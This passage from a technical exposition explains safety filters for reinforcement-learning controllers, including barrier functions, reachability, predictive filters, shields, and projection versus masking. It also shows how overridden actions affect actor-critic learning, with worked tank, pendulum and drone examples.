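Designers can sometimes find $h$ directly from physical insight. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a spacecraft that must not spin too fast. Its rotational energy stays constant when no torque acts on it, so an $h$ based on that energy always permits at least one action, applying no torque. Most plants have no such shortcut. Krasowski and colleagues warn that finding $h$ is especially hard when obstacles move, and that the effort can grow exponentially with the number of state variables.

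A plausible $h$ can also fail because the actuators are too weak. Suppose rain raises the tank's level at a rate of 0.10 and the valve can only add water. At a level of 0.9, the condition permits a rate of at most 0.05, but the valve cannot bring the rate below 0.10. The quadratic program has no solution, and the tank overflows whatever the filter does. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studies such conflicts between safety conditions and actuator limits. For linear plants with linear safety limits, the paper derives certificates that show in advance where a solution exists. It also identifies conflicts that no choice of gain ($\alpha$ here) can remove.

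A small, bounded disturbance is easier to handle because the filter can subtract its maximum effect from the permitted rate. If an unmeasured inflow adds at most 0.02 to the rate, the filter lowers the limit at a level of 0.9 from 0.05 to 0.03.

### The extra margin for sampled control

The barrier condition assumes that the filter can correct the action continuously, not just at each tick. If the tank's controller acted only every 3 seconds, it would hold the permitted rate of 0.05 for that long, and the level would rise from 0.9 to 1.05. With a period of 2 seconds or less, the simple tank stays safe. In more complicated plants, where an action's effect depends on the state, a short period is not enough. *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (2021) therefore adds a margin to the condition. The margin bounds the error that can build up between ticks. A large margin forces stronger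 corrections, so the aim is to find the smallest one that keeps the plant safe.

*Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024) compares the values of $h$ at successive ticks instead of using its rate of change:

$$h(s_{t+1}) - h(s_t) \ \ge\ -\gamma\big(h(s_t)\big) + \delta, \qquad \delta \ \ge\ L M T .$$

The function $\gamma$ limits how much of the remaining room the plant may use in one tick. The margin $\delta$ grows with the sampling period $T$, the steepness $L$ of $h$ and the maximum speed $M$ of the state. If the tank's level can change by at most 0.2 per second and the sampling period is 0.1 seconds, the margin is 0.02. Even with the most permissive choice, $\gamma(h) = h$, the level at the next tick must then be at most 0.98.

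An engineer can also allow a small overshoot and leave a margin for it. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) proves that the state stays within a slightly enlarged set if the error caused by holding the action is small enough. For example, the engineer could set the tank's nominal limit at 0.98 and sample fast enough to keep any overshoot below 0.02.

### Hamilton–Jacobi reachability

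Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes the largest safe set from a model of the plant. The engineer supplies the dynamics, the limits on actions and disturbances, and a function $l(s)$ that is negative in the failure set. The method produces a value function $V(s)$, which is the lowest value of $l$ that the plant will reach starting from $s$ if the controller acts optimally and the disturbances are as harmful as possible. States with a positive value are safe.

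For the braking car, $l$ can be the distance to the wall, and without disturbances the value is

$$V(p,v) = p - \frac{v^2}{2\bar u} .$$

This is the distance left to the wall after braking as hard as possible. At 20 metres per second, it is 10 metres if the wall is 50 metres away and −1 metre if the wall is 39 metres away.

For most plants nobody can write down $V$ as a formula. A computer instead divides the state space into a grid, sets $V = l$ at every point, and repeats the update

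$$V(s) \ \leftarrow\ \min\Big\{\, l(s),\ \max_{a}\,\min_{d}\, V(s') \Big\}$$

until the values settle. Here $d$ is the disturbance and $s'$ the next state. Each pass extends the unsafe region to states from which the plant can't avoid the points already marked unsafe. In continuous time the update becomes a partial differential equation, which *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (2023) writes as

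$$\min\big\{\, \partial V/\partial t + H,\ \ l - V \big\} = 0 ,$$

where $V = l$ at the final time and $H$ is the best rate of change in $V$ that the controller can secure.

During operation, the filter looks up $V$ at the predicted next state. If the value is positive, the proposed action passes. Otherwise, the filter applies the action with the highest value, which also comes from the stored solution. With an exact solution, the filter would be as permissive as safety allows, changing a proposal only when it would take the plant out of the largest safe set. Such a filter is what Oh and colleagues call perfect. Values computed on a real grid have rounding errors, so the threshold has to be slightly above zero.

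The method handles irregular obstacles and bounded disturbances, but the size of the grid limits it to systems with few state variables. With 50 points per variable, four variables need 6.25 million grid points. Six need 15.6 billion, or about 62 gigabytes at four bytes each, and seven need more than 3 terabytes. Krasowski and colleagues put the practical limit at four continuous state variables. A coarse grid on a large computer might raise the limit to about six, but a drone that moves freely in three dimensions has twelve.

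Set-based reachability scales better because it propagates whole shapes instead of individual points. Krasowski and colleagues use it to filter actions for a simulated drone with six state variables that flies in a vertical plane. They compute a safe set in advance and store it as a list of linear inequalities, $Cs \le q$. At each tick the filter encloses every state that the action could lead to in a zonotope, a box-like shape with centre $c$ and edge directions $G$. It accepts the action if

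$$Cc + |CG|\,\mathbf{1} \ \le\ q ,$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. The second term measures how far the shape extends towards each boundary. The computing time grows polynomially with the number of state variables for most kinds of shape, but the method can't represent arbitrary safe sets. Converting the safe set into inequalities also becomes too expensive for larger plants.

### What neural approximations gain and lose

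In *DeepReach*, Bansal and Tomlin (2020) avoid the grid by training a neural network to satisfy the differential equation. The amount of computation then depends on how complicated the boundary is rather than directly on the number of variables. They demonstrate the method on a multi-vehicle collision problem with nine state variables and a narrow-passage problem with ten. According to Oh and colleagues, researchers have since used neural value functions to build filters for walking robots, robotic manipulation, air traffic control and high-speed car racing.

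Approximating the value function with a neural network makes the safety boundary less certain. *Convergence Guarantees for Neural Network-Based Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2024) notes that the approximation error is often hard to quantify when no exact solution is available. It reports earlier evidence that DeepReach came close to the true solution of a three-variable problem after 100,000 training epochs, and it aims to prove that the approximation converges to the true value function everywhere. Such a proof would support the method, but an engineer would still need to know how large the error is in a particular network after training stops.

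*Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes* instead offers a probabilistic guarantee based on testing sampled states. For example, if 3,000 randomly chosen states that the network marks as safe all turn out to be safe in simulation, we can be 95 per cent confident that at most about 0.1 per cent of the marked states are unsafe. But an online learner doesn't visit states at random. If driving fast earns more reward, it may spend much of its time near the boundary, where the network's errors matter most.

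### Predictive safety filters

A predictive safety filter doesn't need the whole safe set in advance. At each tick it looks for a short plan that starts with an action close to the learner's proposal and ends somewhere permanently safe. The engineer supplies a model, the constraints and a safe terminal set $\mathcal{M}$, in which a known controller can keep the plant indefinitely. For a car, $\mathcal{M}$ could contain all the states in which it is standing still. The filter solves

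$$\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{L-1}} \ \lVert a_0 - a^L \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad s_{i+1} = f(s_i, a_i), \quad s_i \notin \mathcal{F}, \quad s_L \in \mathcal{M},$$

starting from the current state and choosing only actions the actuators can perform. The plant executes $a_0$, and the filter stores the rest of the plan.

If the model is accurate, a valid plan will also exist at the next tick, because the remaining $L-1$ actions still lead to the terminal set and the terminal controller can supply one more. So a single valid plan at the start guarantees safety from then on. If the solver fails to find a new plan, the filter in *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) follows the last valid one, as Black-Box Simplex does. The filter can also adjust the learner's action, whereas Black-Box Simplex can only accept or reject it.

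Plans based on an imperfect model must leave a margin for error. The 2018 paper surrounds the predicted path with a tube that widens with each step and contains the true path with a chosen probability. If the position error can grow by 0.05 metres per step, a plan must clear an obstacle by 0.5 metres after ten steps and 2 metres after forty.

The length of the plan also limits how fast the car can go. Suppose each step lasts 0.1 seconds, the car can brake at 5 metres per second squared, and the terminal set contains only standstill. A plan of 20 steps can stop the car from at most 10 metres per second, so the filter would limit the car to that speed, even on an empty road. To allow higher speeds, the engineer can lengthen the plan or prove a larger terminal set safe in advance. Hobbs and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between offline and online computation, and note that longer predictions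 are more sensitive to noise and modelling errors.

The guarantee fails if a disturbance larger than the model allows for pushes the plant into a state from which no valid plan exists. The stored plan may not help, because it started from a different state. *Predictive control barrier functions* (2021) softens the constraints so that the filter can still compute a way back, both in this case and when the plant starts outside the constraints. Moving obstacles make the terminal set change with time, because a place where a car can stop safely now may be in the path of a lorry ten seconds later. Krasowski and colleagues know of no straightforward way to preserve the proof when this happens. In practice, engineers often weaken the requirement so that an unavoidable collision caused by someone else doesn't count as a violation.

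Solving an optimisation problem at every tick can also take too long. For fast plants, versions that account for disturbances often work only with linear models. An alternative that needs less computation is to fix the escape manoeuvre in advance and check only whether it would succeed. Abate, Mote and colleagues (2022) test this on a rotating spacecraft simulator in *Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Attitude Control Under Nondeterministic Assumptions*. The craft must keep pointing within a certain angle of a target despite small disturbing torques.

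Their model has five state variables, two for direction and three for rotation. At each time step, the filter computes a five-dimensional box containing every state that the proposed action could lead to, then a sequence of boxes containing the states the plant could reach from there under the backup controller. It accepts the action if all these boxes satisfy the pointing limit and the last lies inside a small safe set that the researchers verified in advance. A person with a joystick gave unsafe commands, and the filter overrode them when necessary. The check took about 1 millisecond, while the controller updated about ten times a second. The check is fast because it runs one simulation of an enlarged system of equations, which tracks the box's lower and upper corners, instead of following many separate paths.

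### Shields from temporal-logic rules

Some safety rules concern the order or timing of events, not just the current state. Temporal logic expresses such rules with operators for "always", "next" and "until". For a robot, *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the rule $\Box(\neg \text{COLLIDE})$, meaning that no collision occurs at any step. A shield enforces this rule by replacing an action that would break it with another, such as a right turn.

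Consider a tank with levels from 0 to 4, where 4 means overflow. In each tick rain may raise the level by one, and an open drain lowers it by one. To limit wear, a drain that closes must stay closed for at least two ticks. The complete rule is

$$\Box\,\neg\text{overflow} \ \wedge\ \Box\big((\text{open} \wedge \bigcirc\,\text{closed}) \rightarrow \bigcirc\bigcirc\,\text{closed}\big),$$

where $\bigcirc$ means "at the next tick". A barrier function of the water level alone can't express the part about wear, because that part depends on what the drain did earlier.

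The software that builds the shield first translates the rule into an automaton, a small machine that records whatever the rule refers to, in this case whether the drain has just closed. The software then combines the automaton with a finite model of the tank and treats the result as a game between the controller and its environment. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) defines a state in this game as safe if the controller has a strategy that keeps the plant in safe states whatever the environment does.

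The solution works backwards from failure at level 4. Level 3 is also lost if the drain has just closed, because the drain must stay closed for another tick and rain would cause an overflow. Closing the drain at level 2 could lead to that situation, so the shield doesn't allow it, but leaving the drain open there is safe. Closing it at level 1 is safe because two ticks of rain would raise the level only to 3, and the drain could then open in time. The shield therefore lets an open drain close only at level 0 or 1. Without the wear rule, it could also let the drain close at level 2.

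During operation, the shield only has to look up the allowed actions in a table. The original paper, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), identifies the main drawback as the need for an approximate model of which actions are unsafe.

Building the table is practical only for small problems. According to Krasowski and colleagues, the computation needed to construct the automaton grows exponentially with the number of discrete states, and the computation needed to check it during operation grows exponentially with the length of the formula. A continuous plant must first be divided into cells, and splitting each of ten state variables into ten intervals produces ten billion cells. The guarantee applies to the real plant only if the finite model includes every transition the plant can make between cells. If a strong gust can carry a drone across two cells in one tick and the model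 allows only one, the shield may approve an unsafe action.

The methods can be combined. In work that Krasowski and colleagues survey, Li and others translate a temporal-logic rule about the order of tasks into a continuous barrier function and use it with robot arms. This avoids dividing the arms' positions into cells.

### Replacement, projection and masking

The filter can correct an unsafe proposal in different ways. Replacement works like the Simplex switch. If $\varphi(s,a^L) = 0$, the plant executes a safe action $a_t = \psi(s)$ instead of the proposal. The filter may take this action from a fallback controller or draw it at random from $\mathcal{A}_\varphi(s)$. In an intermediate version from the original shielding work, the learner can submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield executes the highest-ranked safe one. Another intermediate version, by Shao and colleagues as described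 by Krasowski and colleagues, tests random actions near the proposal, chooses the closest safe one and uses the fallback if none is safe.

Projection selects the safe action closest to the proposal:

$$a_t = \arg\min_{a \,\in\, \mathcal{A}_\varphi(s)} \lVert a - a^L \rVert .$$

Barrier-function and predictive filters usually do this. The tank filter that cut a rate of 0.20 to 0.05 was an example.

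Masking acts before the learner chooses. It removes the unsafe options and rescales the probabilities of the others so that they add up to 1. If $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the policy originally gave to action $a$, the masked policy is

$$\pi_m(a \mid s) = \frac{\varphi(s,a)\, \pi(a \mid s)}{\sum_{a' \in \mathcal{A}_\varphi(s)} \pi(a' \mid s)} .$$

These corrections can make the same policy behave very differently. Suppose the tank is at 0.9 and the learner chooses among five rates. The barrier condition permits rates up to 0.05, so 60 per cent of the learner's proposals are unsafe. The fallback in this example sets the rate to zero.

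| Rate | Proposed | Replaced by fallback | Replaced at random | Projected | Masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.10 | 5% | 5% | 25% | 5% | 12.5% |
| 0 | 15% | 75% | 35% | 15% | 37.5% |
| 0.05 | 20% | 20% | 40% | 80% | 50% |
| 0.10 | 20% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 40% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Projection moves all the unsafe probability to the boundary, so the plant executes a rate of 0.05 four times out of five. Replacing unsafe actions with the fallback moves that probability to a rate of zero instead. Random replacement adds the same amount to every safe action, including those the learner rarely chooses, which encourages exploration but makes less use of what the policy has learned. Masking preserves the relative probabilities of the safe actions, so a rate of 0.05 remains four times as likely as −0.10.

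Krasowski and colleagues observed that projecting an action onto the edge of the safe range often made the range smaller at the next step, so repeated projection can keep shrinking it. If the tank's learner keeps proposing 0.20, the permitted rate falls from 0.05 to about 0.03 after one second and 0.018 after two. With a fallback that holds the level at 0.9, the permitted rate would stay at 0.05. Krasowski and colleagues suggest projecting to a point some distance inside the boundary instead. They also cite Fisac and colleagues, who argue that the action leading furthest from danger works better than projection when the real environment is uncertain.

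Masking is harder when actions are continuous, because the filter can't list them all. Krasowski and colleagues propose shrinking the full range of actions to fit inside the safe range:

$$\tilde a = (a - \min \mathcal{A})\, \frac{\max \mathcal{A}_\varphi - \min \mathcal{A}_\varphi}{\max \mathcal{A} - \min \mathcal{A}} + \min \mathcal{A}_\varphi .$$

Their method requires both ranges to be boxes with the same centre. Suppose the tank's rates can vary from −0.20 to 0.20. At a level of 0.9, every rate from −0.20 to 0.05 is safe, but the largest safe range centred on zero runs only from −0.05 to 0.05. The filter therefore divides every proposal by four. The learner can no longer drain the tank quickly, even though that would be safe, and a safe proposal of 0.04 becomes 0.01.

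### Choosing a check and a correction

The corrections require different amounts of information from the check. Replacement by a fallback only requires knowing whether the proposed action is safe, so the computation doesn't grow with the number of possible actions. Projection requires a mathematical description of the safe actions that an optimiser can search, and a meaningful distance between actions. This suits motor torques, but there may be no useful distance between "change lane" and "sound the horn". Masking requires the whole set of safe actions. With discrete actions, the computation grows in proportion to their number, which can be very large. For example, five valves with ten settings each have 100,000 combinations.

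Krasowski and colleagues found replacement the easiest method to implement for continuous actions, and it did best on average in their training experiments. Small numerical errors sometimes left their projection problem without a solution. They still consider projection sensible if a barrier function or predictive filter already exists, and suggest keeping a fallback for when the optimiser fails. Masking is simple and works well for discrete actions. However, a mask that runs on the learner's computer has the same weakness as the rover's speed limit in the network's output layer, so the trusted side still has to check each action.

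The best check depends on the plant and on how often its model changes. Reachability tables and shields take a lot of computation beforehand but very little at each tick. A table computed for a new pump may be wrong for a worn one, and recomputing it could take too long. A filter that predicts an escape manoeuvre needs only new model parameters, although someone must still confirm that the terminal set remains safe. None of these checks can detect on its own that the model is wrong, so Fulton and Platzer, whose work Krasowski and colleagues survey, add a second monitor that compares the plant's observed transitions with the model's predictions.

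The checks intervene at different distances from the wall in the earlier example, where a car travels towards it at 20 metres per second with a maximum deceleration of 5 metres per second squared and a tick of 0.1 seconds. An exact reachability filter would let the car hold its speed until it was 42 metres away, because it covers 2 metres before the next tick and then needs 40 to stop. A predictive filter could do the same with a plan of 41 steps. A barrier function with $\alpha = 1$ would start to slow the car at 60 metres. A shield that groups all speeds between 20 and 25 metres per second into one cell would have to assume the car is travelling at 25, which requires at least 62.5 metres to stop.

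For two variables, exact reachability is clearly the best of these options, since it takes little computation and rules out almost no safe states. For a twelve-variable drone, a grid would be too large to compute, and a verified escape manoeuvre with a modest terminal set is usually a more realistic starting point than a neural value function whose errors nobody can bound. The drone will have to stay farther from obstacles, so the filter will override its learner more often.

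## How overridden actions distort the reinforcement-learning update

When a filter overrides a learner's action, the plant responds to the filter's action instead. The plant stays safe, but a reinforcement learner improves by connecting its actions with their results, and the result now comes from a different action. Depending on what it records, the learner may stop improving or shift further towards the actions that the filter rejects.

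### The ordinary update

An actor-critic learner adjusts two sets of parameters, $\phi$ for the critic and $\theta$ for the policy. After action $a$ takes the plant from state $s$ to $s'$ and earns reward $r$, the learner changes $\phi$ to reduce the squared error

$$L(\phi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r + \gamma\, q_\phi(s',a') - q_\phi(s,a)\big)^2\Big].$$

The policy update depends on the kind of policy. A deterministic policy always proposes the same action $\pi_\theta(s)$ in a given state, and its parameters move in the direction

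$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(s)\; \nabla_a q_\phi(s,a)\big],$$

where $J$ is the expected total reward. The second factor is the slope of the critic, which shows whether a slightly larger action would earn more. The first converts that slope into a change in the parameters. If the critic rates an inflow of 0.04 above an inflow of 0.03, the slope is positive and the policy shifts towards higher inflows.

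A stochastic policy draws its action from a probability distribution $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$. Its update is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[\Psi\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big],$$

where $\Psi$ typically measures how much better the outcome was than the learner expected in that state. A positive $\Psi$ makes the action more likely in future and a negative one makes it less likely.

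*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) starts from these formulas and works out how a projection filter affects them. Each formula has a single symbol $a$ for the action, but with a filter $\Phi$ there are two actions. The policy produces the proposal $a^L$, while the reward and the next state come from the executed action $a = \Phi(s, a^L)$.

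In the tank example, the filter permits a rate of at most 0.05 when the level is 0.9. If the learner proposes 0.20, the filter reduces it to 0.05, and a tenth of a second later the level is 0.905 instead of the 0.92 that a rate of 0.20 would have produced. The learner could record that 0.20 led to 0.905, which is true of the tank and filter together, or that 0.05 did, which is true of the tank alone.

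### Four ways to record an overridden action

Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four records. The next state is always the one that the plant actually reached.

| Record | Stored action | Stored reward |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | $a^L$ | $r$ |
| Penalised proposal | $a^L$ | $r$, minus a penalty if the filter intervened |
| Executed action | $a$ | $r$ |
| Both | $a^L$ in one record, $a$ in another | penalised for $a^L$, plain $r$ for $a$ |

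Storing the proposal suits on-policy learning, because the recorded action came from the current policy. But it does little to discourage the learner from proposing 0.20, because the filter replaces each such proposal with a safe action and the learner receives the reward for that action. The penalised record also stores the action the policy proposed, but reduces the reward each time the filter intervenes.

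Storing the executed action attributes the reward to the action that produced it. Off-policy methods can use these records because they already learn from other controllers' data. Krasowski and colleagues warn that this is a problem for on-policy methods, because the current policy did not choose the stored action.

A calculation shows how this can go wrong. Suppose a policy draws its rates from a bell curve with mean $\mu = 0.20$ and standard deviation $\sigma = 0.05$, so the filter changes almost every proposal to 0.05. For this policy, the factor $\nabla \log \pi$ with respect to the mean is

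$$\frac{a - \mu}{\sigma^2}.$$

If the learner stores its proposals, this factor averages zero, so an error in the reward it expects from the state cancels out over many updates. If it stores the executed action, the factor is $(0.05 - 0.20)/0.05^2 = -60$ nearly every time, and the error determines the direction of learning, whatever the merits of the actions. When the learner underestimates the reward, every outcome looks better than expected and the mean falls towards 0.05. When it overestimates the reward, the mean rises further into the rejected range.

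Off-policy learning from executed actions has a different problem. The filter blocks unsafe actions, so the critic gets no data about them. Suppose the reward favours filling the tank, and the critic correctly learns that a rate of 0 is worth 4 points and a rate of 0.05 is worth 5. If the critic extrapolates linearly, it will value a rate of 0.20 at 8 points, and no data will correct this estimate because the plant never executes that rate. If the policy update uses the critic's slope at the proposed action, it will keep raising the proposed rate.

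The error can also spread through the target $r + \gamma q(s',a')$. If $a'$ is an unfiltered proposal, the learner may use the imaginary 8 points when the plant could earn only 5, and so overvalue the states that lead to $s'$. Markgraf and colleagues therefore also apply the projection to $a'$ when the critic learns from executed actions. With action masking, the learner must likewise search for the best next action only among those the mask permits.

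Masking mostly avoids the choice between storing the proposed action and storing the executed one. With discrete actions, the learner can only choose permitted ones, so the two are the same. Masking for continuous actions rescales every action, and Krasowski and colleagues point out that storing the rescaled action would make learning inconsistent, so the learner has to store the action it originally proposed.

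They compared the four records on a simulated drone flying in a vertical plane, using five learning algorithms with ten random seeds each. The penalised proposal gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions, and did better than the average of the same algorithms without a filter. The plain proposal did much worse with projection than with replacement. Storing the executed action, alone or with the proposal, improved performance with projection but reduced it with replacement.

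This is good evidence for the penalised record on that task, but weaker evidence about which record suits which kind of learning, because the comparison averages results across on-policy and off-policy algorithms. The ranking might also have been different if a fixed fallback had replaced the overridden actions, instead of random safe actions.

### Learning from the fallback's actions: the inverted pendulum

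*Neural Simplex Architecture* gives a starker comparison, using a pendulum balanced on a cart. The cart had to stay within 1 metre of a fixed central point and move no faster than 1 metre per second, and the pendulum had to stay within 15 degrees of upright. The fallback was a simple linear controller with a proven recoverable region. At each tick the learner earned up to 10 points, less deductions for moving the cart quickly or letting the pendulum tilt.

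The researchers used two algorithms. TRPO is on-policy and has a stochastic policy, while DDPG is off-policy and has a deterministic one. They trained each in two ways for a million time steps, with at most 500 steps per run:

- In the first, the fallback's action replaced any unrecoverable proposal. The learner trained on that replacement, and the run continued.
- In the second, the learner trained on the unrecoverable proposal itself, with a penalty. Recoverable actions then brought the run to a safe end, but the learner did not train on them.

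The researchers then tested all four policies from the same 1,000 random starting states. A run ended as soon as the policy proposed an unrecoverable action, so no filter overrode that action.

| | TRPO, fallback's actions | TRPO, penalised proposals | DDPG, fallback's actions | DDPG, penalised proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with an unrecoverable proposal | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Average return | 112.53 | 4,603.97 | 61.52 | 4,596.04 |

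The policies trained on the fallback's actions failed in every run, after about 15 steps on average. Those trained on penalised proposals balanced the pendulum for all 500 steps in every run and earned about 92 per cent of the theoretical maximum of 5,000. Replacing the fallback's actions with random recoverable ones did not help, as the resulting policies again proposed an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 tests.

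This is probably because the first method showed the learner what happens after a recoverable action but never what is wrong with an unrecoverable one. During training, the fallback corrected each mistake and the learner kept receiving rewards. DDPG's failure is especially informative because an off-policy algorithm should be able to learn from another controller's actions. Here it could learn from the fallback's actions but still had no data about the actions it needed to avoid.

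In a working sandbox, the fallback would have kept these policies from toppling the pendulum, but it would have intervened repeatedly, and the operator would have gained little from the learner.

The experiment also varied when training runs ended, not only which actions were recorded. Runs that recorded penalised proposals ended at the first unrecoverable action, as test runs did, while runs that recorded the fallback's actions continued. Ending a run is itself a severe penalty, because the learner loses up to 10 points for every remaining step. *Neural Simplex Architecture* describes the penalty for a rejected action as a negative reward, but its reward formula for the pendulum gives such an action 0 points, so most of the penalty must have come from the lost future rewards. Storing penalised proposals while letting the run continue would have separated the two effects. Each combination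 also had only one training run, although a result of 1,000 to 0 with both algorithms is unlikely to be an accident of one random seed.

### Action aliasing

Storing the proposal gives the learner data about rejected actions, but different rejected actions may have identical recorded outcomes. Suppose the tank's learner can propose rates up to 0.30. At a level of 0.9, the filter changes both 0.20 and 0.30 to 0.05. The level rises by the same amount and the reward is the same in both cases, so the learner cannot tell from the record that 0.20 was closer to being acceptable. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing.

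With several actuators, projection loses information in some directions and keeps it in others. Imagine two pumps that can each add or remove water, with a filter that limits their combined rate to 0.05. The closest safe action subtracts the same amount from both pumps:

$$(0.10,\ 0.05) \rightarrow (0.05,\ 0), \qquad (0.20,\ 0.15) \rightarrow (0.05,\ 0).$$

The correction preserves the 0.05 difference between the pumps but discards the original total. The learner can still find out how best to divide the flow between the pumps, but it can't find out from these records that it should ask for less water overall. Projection removes any difference perpendicular to the safety boundary.

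Replacement by a fallback loses even more, because every unsafe proposal leads to the same action, whatever its direction. How much this matters depends on what the replacement is worth. Suppose the operator wants the tank to stay at 0.9, and executing a rate $a$ is worth $10 - 1000a^2$ points. A rate of 0 is worth 10 points, a rate of 0.05 is worth 7.5 and a rate of −0.10 is worth nothing. An unsafe proposal earns 7.5 points with projection, but an average of 5.8 if the filter chooses at random among these three safe rates. Random replacement therefore acts as a small built-in penalty, which may explain why the plain proposal record worked better with replacement than with projection on the drone.

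### The filter as part of the environment or part of the policy

There are two consistent ways to write the filter into the update. The first treats it as part of the environment. The learner acts on a combined system of filter and plant, the critic learns a value $q^E(s,a^L)$ for each proposal, and the learning algorithm stays exactly as it was. The policy update is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(s)\; \nabla_{a^L}\, q^E(s,a^L)\big].$$

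In the second set-up, the filter is the last layer of the policy. The critic learns a value $q^P(s,a)$ for executed actions only, and the update has to pass through the projection:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(s)\; \nabla_{a^L}\Phi(s,a^L)\; \nabla_a\, q^P(s,a)\big].$$

The middle factor is the projection's Jacobian, a matrix that describes how each part of the executed action changes with each part of the proposal.

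In the tank example, both updates become zero, but for different reasons. Suppose again that the best rate is 0 and the policy proposes 0.20. With the filter in the environment, an accurate critic assigns 7.5 points to every rate above 0.05, so its slope at 0.20 is zero. With the filter in the policy, the critic evaluates the executed rate of 0.05, where its slope is −100. This slope correctly indicates that a lower rate would earn more. But changing the proposal from 0.20 to 0.19 leaves the executed rate at 0.05, so the Jacobian is zero. The update multiplies the slope by this zero, which discards the information in the slope.

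For the two pumps with a combined limit, the Jacobian of an unsafe proposal is

$$\frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The Jacobian has rank 1 instead of 2, so it passes on changes in only one direction, the difference between the pumps. If each pump had its own limit of 0.05, a proposal above both limits would land on the corner $(0.05, 0.05)$ and the Jacobian would be zero. Researchers call this the zero-gradient problem. Markgraf and colleagues note that corners make it worse because several constraints apply at once.

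A simulated drone with two thrusters illustrates both effects. Its state was fixed, a critic was trained for that state, and a deterministic policy was updated 50 times. Without a filter, the policy reached the best safe action. With the filter in the environment, it never entered the safe range, and even after projection its action would not have been the best safe one. With the filter in the policy, it moved along the safety boundary but not at right angles to it. In a second example, a vehicle had to find its way around obstacles, and the policy with the built-in filter got stuck at a corner of the safe range.

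Looking at a single fixed state often overstates the problem. In a full training run, the policy uses the same parameters in many states, so updates from states where the filter does not intervene can also change the actions it proposes near the boundary.

Aliasing may also do no harm while the filter is present. If the operator wanted the tank to fill as quickly as possible, 0.05 would be the best safe rate, and the filter would reduce a policy's repeated proposals of 0.20 to that rate. But the policy would still depend on the filter, much like the pendulum policies trained on the fallback's actions.

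### Where the two set-ups agree

Markgraf and colleagues prove that the optimal values are the same whether the filter is treated as part of the policy or part of the environment. They assume that the set of safe actions is convex, so that each proposal has a single closest safe action. In both set-ups, the state determines the proposal, the filter turns it into an executed action, and the plant responds, so the best achievable reward is the same. The theorem does not guarantee that either learner will achieve that reward.

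For some stochastic policies, the agreement extends to every update. Algorithms such as A2C (advantage actor-critic) learn a value $v(s)$ for each state, with no action in it, and compute how much better than expected an outcome was from

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma\, v(s_{t+1}) - v(s_t), \qquad \Psi_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l},$$

where $\lambda$ controls how much weight later steps receive. Only rewards and states appear here, and these are the same wherever one draws the line. The remaining factor, $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a^L \mid s)$, uses the proposal in both set-ups. Two learners that start with the same parameters and see the same data therefore stay identical.

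When the filter is part of the policy, the update can still use the probability of the proposed action. Gros and others proved that this gives a correct gradient on average, and Markgraf and colleagues rely on their proof. The probability of the executed action is harder to use because projection concentrates probability on the safety boundary, as it did when the tank executed a rate of 0.05 four times out of five. The resulting distribution generally has no usable formula.

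Aliasing still affects these stochastic learners, because all proposals with the same correction have the same expected outcome. They escape it by exploring. If the proposals have a mean of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.10, about 7 per cent of them are at or below 0.05, and the learner can compare those with the rest. If the standard deviation is 0.05, only about one proposal in 740 is that low. A policy that becomes less random before it leaves the rejected range may therefore get stuck there.

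### Where the two set-ups differ

With a deterministic policy, performance can depend on whether the safety filter is treated as part of the environment or part of the policy. Markgraf and colleagues trained TD3, a successor to DDPG, on four simulated tasks, with seven training runs for each method. The two set-ups performed almost equally on a pendulum. On a drone, an obstacle course and a building's energy system, TD3 did clearly better with the filter in the environment. Several runs with the filter in the policy failed to converge. A2C gave the same results in both set-ups, as expected from the proof.

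Markgraf and colleagues' explanation is that the Jacobian always has its missing directions, whereas the critic is perfectly flat only if it is perfectly accurate. A real neural network smooths the corner where the flat part begins, which leaves some slope for the policy to follow. This fits the results, but the slope can point the wrong way. When the tank should stay at 0.9, the true value falls as the rate approaches 0.05 and then becomes flat. A smoothed version keeps falling slightly beyond 0.05, so it guides the policy back towards safe rates. When the tank should fill quickly, the true value rises until the rate reaches 0.05, and the same smoothing pushes the proposed rate further into the rejected range.

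Putting the filter in the policy also requires more computation, because every update must differentiate through an optimisation problem. In these experiments, training took 3 to 12 times as long, even with the improved updates that made the method competitive. The extra computation alone could rule the method out for a learner that updates on board a small machine.

Mixing the two set-ups is worse than choosing either. According to Krasowski and colleagues, Gros and others found that Q-learning, which chooses actions directly from a critic, works unmodified if it stores the proposals, while policy-gradient methods must include the projection in the gradient to learn stably. Treating the filter as part of the environment fits this advice if the critic also learns from proposals. But if the critic is trained on executed actions and its slope is then taken at the proposal without the Jacobian,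 the learner follows the imaginary 8 points for a rate of 0.20.

### Abrupt switching

A filter that replaces actions adds another problem, because its correction can jump. At a level of 0.9, a proposal of 0.049 passes, while a proposal of 0.051 triggers the fallback, which sets the rate to zero. Projection would have reduced the second proposal only to 0.05. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* that such jumps increase the variance of the policy gradient and bias the critic's estimates. They cite earlier work for this and do not measure the variance themselves.

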